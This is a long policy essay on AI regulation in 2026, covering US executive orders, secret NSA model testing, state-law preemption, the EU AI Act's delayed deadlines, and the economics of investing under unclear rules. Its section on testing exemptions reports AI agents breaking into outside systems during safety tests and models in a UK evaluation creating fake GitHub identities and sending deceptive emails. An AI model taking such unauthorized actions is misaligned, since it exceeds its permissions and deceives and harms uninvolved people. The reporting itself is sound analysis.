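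The administration had begun to shift before the election. In mid-October Clayton said his task force was considering mandatory incident reports and cited the visa applications as a reason. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force is due to report in February 2027, when the president will face a Democratic Congress. Its report must also cover the possible harm from excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Sacks is leading the task force's study of the risks, so the argument from May is likely to come up again.

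*AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios column reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that the leading labs renewed their calls for limits within hours of one another on November 30. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each lab proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Sacks replied that Amodei's plan was "regulatory capture," in which large companies get rules that they can afford and startups cannot. When AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption so they could slow down together, the administration called the request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first call, Congress had passed no new law.

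### A rival as a reason to stop

Fear of China can also persuade a government to slow its own companies down. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken the encryption that protects internet traffic, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), and the administration asked the labs to pause the work, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the results. The labs guard their own secrets, and China could use a stolen code-breaking method as well as the United States could.

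The NSA may have asked the labs to limit the research rather than stop it entirely. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, they were to continue only through small, tightly defined teams that coordinated with the agency. Ollie Whitehouse, a senior British cybersecurity official, confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery but said it posed no immediate danger.

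On December 5 the two companies responded in a joint statement, which OpenAI published. They said they had restricted access to the findings, were keeping their methods secret and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They announced no pause and said that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The news agency AFP, in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026), took this to mean that the tests were continuing.

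Officials who had objected to 90 days of voluntary testing now wanted to hold research back, while companies whose leaders had asked for a slowdown now argued that one would be useless. The companies can partly defend their position because this research shows defenders what to fix. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. But they also need to explain why a rival would catch up if they paused this research and not if they paused the rest. The best explanation is that a general slowdown would bind every lab.

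VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime." He does not name the models, so the claim is hard to check, but it is consistent with the blocked expansion of Project Glasswing and the ban in June. If he is right, the June order's statement that it creates no preclearance requirement is legally accurate but misleading about how the government behaves.

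### Europe postpones

The European Union, by contrast, already had a law, the AI Act, which set a series of deadlines for companies. The largest group of duties covers "high-risk" systems, which help make decisions about people in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, or which control critical infrastructure. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight. Those duties were due to start on August 2, 2026.

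In July 2025, executives from more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause of the EU's AI Act, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules were hurting Europe's ability to compete. The European Commission refused. In September Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank who had written an influential report on Europe's weak competitiveness, also called for a pause of the act's rules for high-risk AI systems. The Trump administration had been pressing Europe to loosen its technology rules since Vance's speech in Paris that February.

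In November the Commission changed its mind and proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would use to show that they complied. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the aims as cutting the regulatory burden and dealing with acknowledged problems in putting the law into practice.

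More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions objected to the delay and called the wider package, which also loosened data protection rules, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Their strongest argument is that people whom an AI system wrongly turns down for a job or a loan will have to wait longer for protection, whatever the state of competition with the United States or China.

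Parliament and the member states agreed on amendments to the AI Act in May 2026. The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Duties | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
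| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | 4 months |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | unchanged | none |

The executives got most of the two-year delay they had asked for, but the duties remained. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus also added new prohibited uses of AI and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause.

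Europe's choice of what to delay suggests that, unlike Washington, it mainly feared its companies would fall behind in using AI. It postponed the high-risk rules, which fall on banks, hospitals, manufacturers and software firms across Europe, and the delay helps those companies adopt AI. The rules for the most capable general-purpose models fall mostly on American companies, and Europe let the Commission's enforcement powers start on time. A government trying to win the race to superintelligence would have done the reverse, but Europe has few frontier developers to protect.

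The EU needed eight months, a parliamentary vote and the agreement of its member states to move a deadline, while in Washington a few phone calls stopped an order that its drafters had worked on for weeks. European companies therefore had more warning, though they could not be sure until the last week that the deadline would move.

### What else explains the decisions

In Washington, each of the four alarms in 2026 got a response, but never a general rule that companies had to follow.

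| Alarm | Washington's response | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos finds thousands of security holes | Early government access, up to 30 days | Voluntary |
| Doubts about the safeguards on two Anthropic models | Ban of about two weeks | Binding on one company |
| AI agents break into outside systems | White House Accord | Voluntary |
| AI models find weaknesses in encryption | Request to pause research; public warning to upgrade | A request |

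Fear of losing to China explains some of this, but lobbying may explain more. Zuckerberg and Musk run companies that would have faced the testing, and they reached Trump directly. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, contrasts their influence with the many MAGA voters who favor regulation. But Axios reported that most tech companies had broadly supported testing and that several of their leaders were on their way to the ceremony.

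Chip exports help test the two explanations. The administration licensed H200 sales to Chinese companies, which it would hardly have done if it cared above all about its lead over China. Nvidia wanted those sales, just as some developers wanted the order stopped. Trump may have believed that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology, which would reconcile the two decisions. But a president who dislikes regulation and listens to executives would have made both decisions even without a theory about China.

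Divisions inside the government also made firm rules less likely. Treasury Secretary Bessent reportedly took the risks seriously and wanted the order signed, while Sacks fought it. Agencies disagreed about who should run the program. A voluntary program is an easy compromise in such a dispute, because officials who want rules get a process and those who don't can say nobody has to take part.

A president cannot create a general licensing system for AI by executive order, and Prairie Public noted that new regulation would have to come from Congress. This limit may also explain why the mandatory draft disappeared. But Trump chose not to use some of the power he had. In 2023 Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report their largest training runs, and Trump's own officials had used export controls against Anthropic.

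Congress could go further, and after the election it has more members who want to. They would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to reach him.

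## Why the rules are unclear

Until Congress acts, an AI developer in the United States must obey the laws of every state where it does business, while the federal government tries to get rid of some of those laws. European companies have a single AI law, but many cannot tell which part of it applies to them.

### Who makes the rules

State lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that wants one national standard. The group estimates that overriding state laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group's own economist assumed. Its president, Matt Schruers, makes a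 better argument when he points out, as Keith reports, that some online safety laws make companies check users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do it.

Federal preemption could end such conflicts. Under the Constitution, a federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it, but an executive order can do so only if a statute authorizes it. Congress has not passed such a statute for AI.

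| When | Attempt to override state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | The Justice Department set up a task force; other steps stalled |
| March 2026 | White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | No legal force |
| June 2026 | Three-year ban in the draft Great American AI Act | The sponsors' next bill, the FRONTIER Act, had a narrower clause |
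| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission's policy statement | Still a proposal in late November |

In Executive Order 14365, Trump told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify those laws. In May 2026, about two months after that deadline, National Law Review still listed the department's evaluation as stalled. States therefore stood to lose money without knowing which laws the department would consider onerous.

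The Federal Trade Commission has proposed that existing federal law already overrides parts of state laws like Colorado's AI Act of 2024. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the Colorado law, so a court could have settled part of the dispute. But in May the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

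The administration can also influence state law without suing, as it did in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, sponsored a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. After it cleared a House committee without dissent, the White House wrote to a Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable." The bill died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. A company trying to predict state law therefore has to guess at political pressure as well as court rulings.

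The proposed three-year ban, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June, would have replaced this confusion with uncertainty about which state laws it covered. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use such a clause in court to get state laws struck down. Judges would then have had to decide one law at a time whether the ban applied.

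Rep. Trahan's latest outline of the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws stand, an approach called "floor preemption," but it can be hard to tell which law is stricter. Fiefia's Utah bill put its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, requires a safety framework only from companies that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The Utah bill would therefore have been stricter with a company that had $600 million in annual revenue and had spent $800 million on AI development. But it would have given that company 15 days to report a safety incident, while the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours. A court might reach a different answer depending on whether it compared the two laws as a whole or duty by duty.

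It is also unclear who in Congress will write the final version. Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November, so states may act before Congress does.

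### Which models the government wants to see

Under the June executive order, the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" and so qualify for early government testing. The agencies had until August 1 to finish the classified hacking test used to make that decision and a framework for using it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

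On August 4, officials went through the finished framework with a group of AI companies. The White House does not plan to publish it, so companies that were not invited do not know what it contains, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) listed which models it covers among the unanswered questions.

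Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people close to the briefings. It reportedly covers models that are closed, "state-of-the-art" and a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined the last two terms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, also reports that open-weight models appear to be left out. This spares their American makers some work, but they do not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some worry that customers will prefer closed models that the government has tested.

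For chips, however, Washington publishes the limits, so an exporter can work out whether an H200 qualifies for case-by-case review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, points out that export rules have long included public limits for computer hardware and encryption while officials kept their testing methods secret. She thinks a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will want to review the model. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, likewise accepts that test details should stay classified but sees no reason to hide the definitions.

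Some secrecy may be reasonable, because if officials published the exact score that triggers a review, a developer could train a model to land just below it. But officials could instead describe the capability that triggers a review, such as "can break into a defended corporate network without human help." A developer would then know roughly where it stood, and China would learn very little.

The length of the review is unclear too. The order allows up to 30 days. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through two weeks of restricted access before its release this summer. De Mooy argues this showed that nobody had defined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it, or what happens when it expires.

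On September 29 Trump signed another order, which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." It also gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to send him a proposed legal definition. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), and no text appears to have been public by early December. Only Congress could put a new definition into law.

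For now, the federal government uses "superintelligence" to mean what "artificial intelligence" meant before, so the term includes spam filters. Researchers and campaigners use it for something far more capable. The ban on superintelligence that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar want would cover all AI if it used the administration's meaning, so its drafters will have to write their own definition.

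### Which tier a product belongs to

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers by how much harm they could do. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, estimates how many German startups belong in each tier. The institute's researchers collected public descriptions of 628 startups and their 2,451 uses of AI, had a language model classify the uses, and then had legal experts review the results. They assigned each startup the tier of its riskiest use.

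| Tier | What the law requires | German startups |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | The use is illegal, as with social scoring by governments | 0 |
| High-risk | Risk management, records, human oversight | 142 (25.4%) |
| Transparency | Tell users that they are dealing with AI; mark AI-generated content | 147 (26.3%) |
| Low-risk | Nothing binding | 270 (48.3%) |

The researchers could not classify another 69 startups because details were missing or the risk level depended on how customers would use the product. The high-risk share would be 34% if all 69 were high-risk and 23% if none were. The tier matters a great deal to a small company because complying with the high-risk rules is expensive. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that compliance for one high-risk product would cost a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year.

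A startup that makes hiring software, for example, may be unable to tell whether its product is high-risk. A program that ranks applicants is high-risk, but the law exempts narrow procedural tasks, such as spotting duplicate applications, unless the program also profiles people. Suppose a startup's program sorts applications by years of experience, and some customers read only the top 20. The startup may consider it a filing tool, but a regulator may conclude that it decides who gets an interview.

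The institute's figures do not quite support its conclusion that the high-risk share is far above the 5% to 15% that the Commission predicted in 2021. The Commission was counting uses, while the institute was counting startups, which had about four uses each. If every high-risk startup had only one high-risk use, about 6% of uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. If all of their uses were high-risk, the share would be about 25%. The Commission's prediction may well have been too low, but this study isn't enough to tell.

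Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) came closer to the Commission's measure by asking 113 startups in six countries about their main product. By the companies' own judgment, between 33% and 50% of the products would be high-risk. But the companies were judging a draft that changed before it became law, and about a third had not studied the draft before the survey. The startup centers and AI associations behind the survey also wanted lighter rules. The survey is therefore better evidence of how many startups feared being classed as high-risk than of how many belong in that tier.

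The Commission was supposed to explain the high-risk category by February 2, 2026, six months before the duties were due to begin, but it didn't publish draft guidelines until May 19. The institute's researchers had finished their study before then, and they concede that they may have misclassified some companies. Lawmakers had agreed on May 7 to postpone the duties, which gave startups more time to read the draft.

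### Whether the law applies during testing

AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during safety tests in 2026. Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not apply, because it contains an exemption for research. By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December.

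The exemption covers research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Its purpose is sensible, since a developer has to be able to build something dangerous to learn how to make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face seems to qualify because it began in a test of an unreleased model.

But the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions." The Commission could argue that a test stopped being a laboratory test once the agents were inside another company's computers. OpenAI could answer that the law defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and that nobody intended the attack. The text allows that reading, but lawmakers can hardly have wanted the result. A company that planned a careful trial with real users would face more rules than one that lost control of its agents by accident.

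Other parts of the law suggest that developers have duties while a model is still in development. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold for the most capable models, and it may learn this before training ends. The Act's preamble also says these developers should manage risks throughout a model's life. The exemption does not protect developers from other laws, so a national prosecutor could still treat a break-in as a computer crime if they could show intent.

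The developer doesn't always run the test, either. In July the UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off some of their safeguards for a cybersecurity evaluation. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. It would be odd to fine Anthropic or OpenAI for a test that a government designed, but that doesn't help the people who received the emails.

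If the Commission opens a case, the companies can challenge its decision in the EU's courts, so the meaning of the exemption could remain unclear for years.

### How officials use their discretion

When officials can decide case by case, companies have to worry about whether those officials like them. Londoño raised this worry about the June order, and CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* quotes him calling the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent." His example was Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. That month the administration shut off two of Anthropic's models, for nineteen days by De Mooy's count.

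The evidence does not show that the shutdown was a punishment. The administration's stated reason, weak safeguards against hacking, is plausible. On the day Trump signed the June order, Anthropic said it had given 150 more organizations access to Mythos, about a month after officials had blocked an earlier expansion. If the government had wanted to hurt the company, it would probably have stopped this expansion too.

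Outsiders cannot tell a justified shutdown from a vindictive one because the criteria are secret. Londoño notes that people can also suspect favoritism whenever a model passes a secret review. To address this, De Mooy proposes written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal, and automatic release when the review period ends. She also wants published criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organizations that get early access to the best models, since companies on that list can use them before others.

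The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. This would take extra time but leave the final decision with the agencies.

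Outsiders have lost one way to see how officials judge models. The administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. But CAISI and its British counterpart did publish an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the pause apparently allowed reports on foreign models.

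People on both sides of the debate over AI regulation dislike the secrecy. Adam Thierer, who wants few rules, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime." Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said a rulebook does not work if only technology companies know what is in it.

### Why the ambiguity persists

The rules are unclear partly because nobody knows enough to write precise ones. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares AI to the airplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of accidents and research to make safe. It suggests that no good test for AI exists yet, so the government is not hiding one. Experts also tend to underestimate fast growth. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that solar power would level off,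 while the industry grew by about 25% a year. They expect AI to be even harder to regulate well than earlier technologies.

Officials cannot say exactly which models are dangerous because they don't know, but that doesn't explain why they keep their best guess secret. The rules for Europe's high-risk tier are unclear mainly because the exceptions are loosely worded and the guidance was late. Regulators understand hiring software, an ordinary product in that tier.

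Rivalry gives governments another reason not to commit to fixed rules. Suppose Congress required a 30-day review while the United States was seven months ahead. If the lead fell to two months, shortening the review would take another act of Congress. Officials can change a voluntary framework in an afternoon. They can also tighten it just as fast, so a developer cannot rely on it staying lenient.

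Vague wording can also hold a coalition together. Members of Congress agree that the country needs a national AI framework but are deeply divided over its scope, enforcement and how far it should override state laws, according to Mintz's *2026 AI Policy And Semiconductor Outlook* (2026). In April, Reps. Obernolte and Lieu introduced a bill that combined more than 20 earlier proposals. It left open preemption, liability and which duties would be mandatory, all of which would have split its supporters. The White House Accord similarly allows that it may eventually make sense to turn its promises into law, according to Business Standard, so companies that want a law and an administration that doesn't could both sign it.

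Some people also gain from unclear rules. Officials keep the power to decide each case as they see fit. According to Nolan's source, only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Those companies now know more about it than their smaller competitors do, so they have less reason than anyone else to press for publication. They didn't necessarily ask for secrecy. When Trump signed the June order, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for safety frameworks developed through democratic institutions with broad input.

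### When flexible wording helps

A duty to drive carefully is vaguer than a speed limit, but it also covers ice, fog and anything else lawmakers did not list. Drivers can cope with that vagueness because courts have applied the duty many thousands of times, and most people can recognize an icy road. Judges will have few chances to explain what a vague duty means for frontier AI, because only a few companies build frontier models and they rarely end up in court over safety. Regulators therefore have to explain more in advance.

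Fixed limits on training computation go out of date, and a developer can make a finished model more dangerous without exceeding them, for example by training it further on a narrow skill. De Mooy therefore recommends using these limits only to decide which models to examine more closely, then testing what those models can do. She would let officials update the criteria as the technology changes.

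The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are fairly clear about how the Commission can single out a model below the computing threshold. It has to consider factors listed in the law, including how many businesses use the model. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider. A company can read these rules before it starts training. The American framework gives officials at least as much freedom, but it has no public list of factors and no right of appeal.

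A flexible rule is useful to a startup that sells hiring software if someone tells the company in time how the rule applies. An exact list of high-risk programs would have missed new ones and included harmless ones, so the exceptions for narrow tasks are worth having. The AI Act also requires member states to set up channels where small companies can ask about their own cases. The officials who answer need guidance too, and the Commission published none for the high-risk tier until its draft of May 2026.

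## Where firms and startups take their risks when rules are unclear

A startup that cannot find out whether its hiring software is high-risk still has to decide whether to build it. If it builds now, the final rules may make the product unprofitable, but if it waits for them, a competitor may take its customers.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a project costs 100, which the firm cannot recover. The project will return 160 if the rules are light and 60 if they are strict, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The average return is 110, so investing now is worth 10. But the firm can also wait a year, see the rules, and invest only if they are light. That gives it an even chance of gaining 60, which is worth 30 next year and about 27 today at a discount rate of 10%. Waiting is worth 17 more than investing now because the firm avoids the loss of 40 under strict rules.

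A firm that was certain of getting back 110 on an investment of 100 would invest at once, since a gain of 10 today is better than the same gain next year. It would do the same if it was certain of 105. A somewhat stricter rule that everyone understands can therefore bring more investment this year than an unsettled rule with a higher average return.

A firm gains more by waiting when the two possible returns are further apart. The average return is 110 in every row below, so investing now is always worth 10.

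| Return under light rules | Return under strict rules | Project's worth if the firm waits | Chance of losing the market at which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 110 | 9 | it never waits |
| 120 | 100 | 9 | it never waits |
| 140 | 80 | 18 | 45% |
| 160 | 60 | 27 | 63% |
| 180 | 40 | 36 | 73% |

Small ambiguities don't delay investment, as the second row shows. The last column adds the risk that a competitor takes the market during the year. If that risk is 50%, the value of waiting falls from 27 to about 14, and the firm still waits. Above about 63%, it does better to invest now. Waiting can also be unprofitable if the competitor takes only part of the market. A latecomer that kept 60% of it would earn 96 under light rules, which is less than the project costs.

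Unclear rules therefore delay a firm with no close rivals but hardly slow firms, such as frontier AI developers, that expect to lose their market within months. *Investment under uncertainty, competition and regulation* (2013) extends this kind of calculation to projects, such as buildings, where only one firm can go ahead and a regulator may influence which one. Moving first may not be enough to win such a project, so firms probably have less reason to hurry.

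The decision also depends on how much of its money the firm could recover and how much it costs to wait. If the firm could get back 95 of its 100 on learning that the rules were strict, investing now would be slightly better than waiting. A startup that rents another company's model by the month is close to that position, but one that trains its own model is not. A startup that pays 2 a month in salaries would use up 24 of the 27 over a year of waiting, so it would do better to invest now or close. Large firms can usually afford to wait longer.

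A firm can also run a small trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can adopt AI fully, run a pilot or wait while the technology keeps improving. The uncertainty in the model comes from technical progress, but the same reasoning applies to unclear rules. If a pilot costs 5 and teaches the staff enough to raise the later return by 15, the project in the main example is worth 29, a little more than waiting without a pilot. The pilot only helps if the firm is prepared to stop afterwards, since it just delays adoption if managers would go ahead whatever the rules turned out to be.

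### Delay

Past data make it hard to separate the delay caused by strict rules from the delay caused by uncertain ones, because strictness and uncertainty tend to change together. *When Do Firms Invest Green* (Dolls, Link and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with an experiment on carbon prices, which companies in some European industries have to pay for their emissions. In February 2026, 830 German manufacturers each rated five hypothetical investments that would cut their emissions, on a scale from −5 to +5. Each description gave an expected carbon price between €50 and €200 a ton and a range of uncertainty around it, from none to plus or minus 100%. The researchers set both at random.

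The average firm rejected the investment at an emissions price of €50 and clearly favored it at €175, because cutting emissions saves more money when the price is high. But when the €175 price could vary by plus or minus 100%, from zero to €350, firms were only about as willing to invest as they were at a guaranteed €50.

Firms that considered climate policy credible also rated the investments 1.35 points higher than firms that did not. Based on the experiment's figures, the price would have to rise by about €150 to have the same effect. This result is weaker because the researchers could not randomly assign trust in the government, and companies that already liked green investments may have been more willing to trust it.

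The firms answered a questionnaire and spent no money. A higher carbon price also rewards green investment, while a stricter AI rule usually burdens an AI company. The lesson for AI is that doubt about a policy can matter as much as its strength.

In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a review for Brookings, Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) find mixed evidence on whether regulation reduces innovation and much more consistent evidence that uncertainty does, especially among smaller firms. Much of that evidence comes from fields far from AI, such as nanomedicine and monetary policy, but the pattern fits the theory. The review also calls uncertainty "far more disruptive to innovation than regulation itself." Only a study that measures both can support that claim, and the carbon experiment, which did, found effects of about equal size over the ranges it tested.

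Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that companies facing unclear carbon rules did not necessarily postpone their investments. Some wanted to secure resources that would help them compete, some wanted to make better use of what they already had, and some were responding to outside pressure. The first motive is much like that of the rival in the example above.

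The best evidence on AI comes from an experiment with managers. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) surveyed more than a thousand managers in the United States. Some first read about a proposed general AI law, their industry regulator's plans for AI, existing law on matters such as negligence and discrimination, or California's privacy act. Those who read about the general law planned to use AI in about 16% fewer business processes. They also wanted to spend more of their AI budget on strategy and less on training employees and buying AI software. The drop in planned use was larger in firms with less than $10 million in revenue.

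Brookings' later summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices*, reports that all four texts lowered managers' planned use of AI, including the reminder of laws already in force. That reminder mentioned no new rule, but it may have made managers realize they did not know how existing laws applied to AI, or simply made them think about being sued. Each text probably conveyed both the burden of regulation and uncertainty about it, so the experiment cannot separate the two. The managers also answered years before chatbots made AI familiar, and they reported only their plans.

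Later surveys mostly come from organizations with something to gain from the answers. The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies that wants Europe to pause its rules, found that nearly 60% of small European tech companies had delayed products because of regulation, compared with 44% of small American ones (Jones, 2025, *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). According to the association's own account (ACT, 2026), an outside polling firm, TechnoMetrica, surveyed the more than 1,000 companies in the EU, Britain and the United States.

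The United States has no general AI law, yet 44% of small companies there report delays, so Europe's stricter rules probably account for no more than about 16 points of its 60%. Most of the AI Act's duties had not begun when the group published its results in October 2025, so companies were reacting to other laws or to what they expected.

The law firm Dentons surveyed 450 business leaders in Britain, Ireland and the Middle East and concluded that an "ambiguity trap" was delaying their use of AI, according to Startups Magazine's *AI investment trapped by regulatory uncertainty*. Another law firm, Littler, surveyed 300 American business leaders and found that 84% expected changes in AI policy to affect their operations, up from 42% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Policy Concerns Leapfrog DEI Worries in Survey of Executives* (2026). Both firms sell advice on AI rules. Littler's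 finding also shows only that leaders expect change, and some may be investing as fast as ever.

### Smaller steps

A firm that doesn't want to stop can choose a less ambitious project. The clearest example is how German firms responded to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies collect and use personal data. The EU adopted it in 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation* (Rammer, Blind and Niebel, 2022) uses a long-running survey of German firms to estimate the law's effect on their innovation. It estimates that the law led firms to innovate more overall, but shifted their work from new kinds of product toward improvements to existing ones. Larger and older firms gained more sales from those improvements than smaller and younger ones did.

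There are two likely reasons for the shift. Complying with a strict law takes up people who could otherwise have developed something new. And when the rules are uncertain, a firm can still be fairly sure that an improved version of an accepted product will be acceptable. The German survey does not show how much each of the two effects contributed. The shift appeared both in firms that said the law made innovation harder and in the smaller group that said it helped.

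Medical devices allow a better test, because the same regulator handles the first product of a kind and the ones that follow it. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School studied 30 years of American approvals in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). The first device of a kind spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in the approval process than the ones that followed, which implies about 28 months instead of 21. She estimated the cost of that delay at 7% or more of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

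Stern found that approval times for medical devices had little to do with how novel the technology was, but that published guidance shortened them. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, she looked at nine kinds of device for which the regulator had issued guidelines and found that approvals for later entrants then took about 40% less time. Before the guidelines, neither the maker nor the regulator was sure which tests the maker should run or how to judge the results.

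The first company pays to find out what the regulator wants, and its competitors benefit from the answer, so companies have a reason to let someone else go first. Small companies seem to wait, since the share of firms short of money was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers.

In Europe, the first startup to take a new kind of hiring program through the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI will have to work out with regulators what counts as adequate human oversight, and the next startup can copy the answer. *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommends that regulators talk to firms before a launch and treat their own guidance as a safe harbor. A company that followed the guidance would be safe from penalties, while one with a better idea could still try it. That freedom matters as much as the protection, because guidance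 that regulators treat as compulsory would push everyone toward the same cautious product.

Longer approvals also discourage new devices even when the rules are clear. Patents usually run for 20 years from filing, so a maker that needs ten years to develop a device and one year to get it approved has nine years of protection left. If approval takes three years, it has seven. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 model in which three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort for Europe by about 13%. The review presents this model and a new survey of manufacturers as an advance on older evidence, which relied largely on companies' own reports. The advance is mostly in the model, since the survey also relies on self-reports.

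### Choosing another country

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply with the rules or evade them, and the government enforces the rules or tolerates the evasion. A company that finds the market too costly can leave. Their model has no numbers, but in an invented example, a company earns 30 from selling an AI product in a country where the fine for breaking the rules is 100.

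| Cost of complying | Chance of a fine | Profit if it complies | Expected profit if it evades | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 10 | 20 | Evade |
| 20 | 25% | 10 | 5 | Comply |
| 40 | 25% | −10 | 5 | Evade |
| 40 | 35% | −10 | −5 | Leave |

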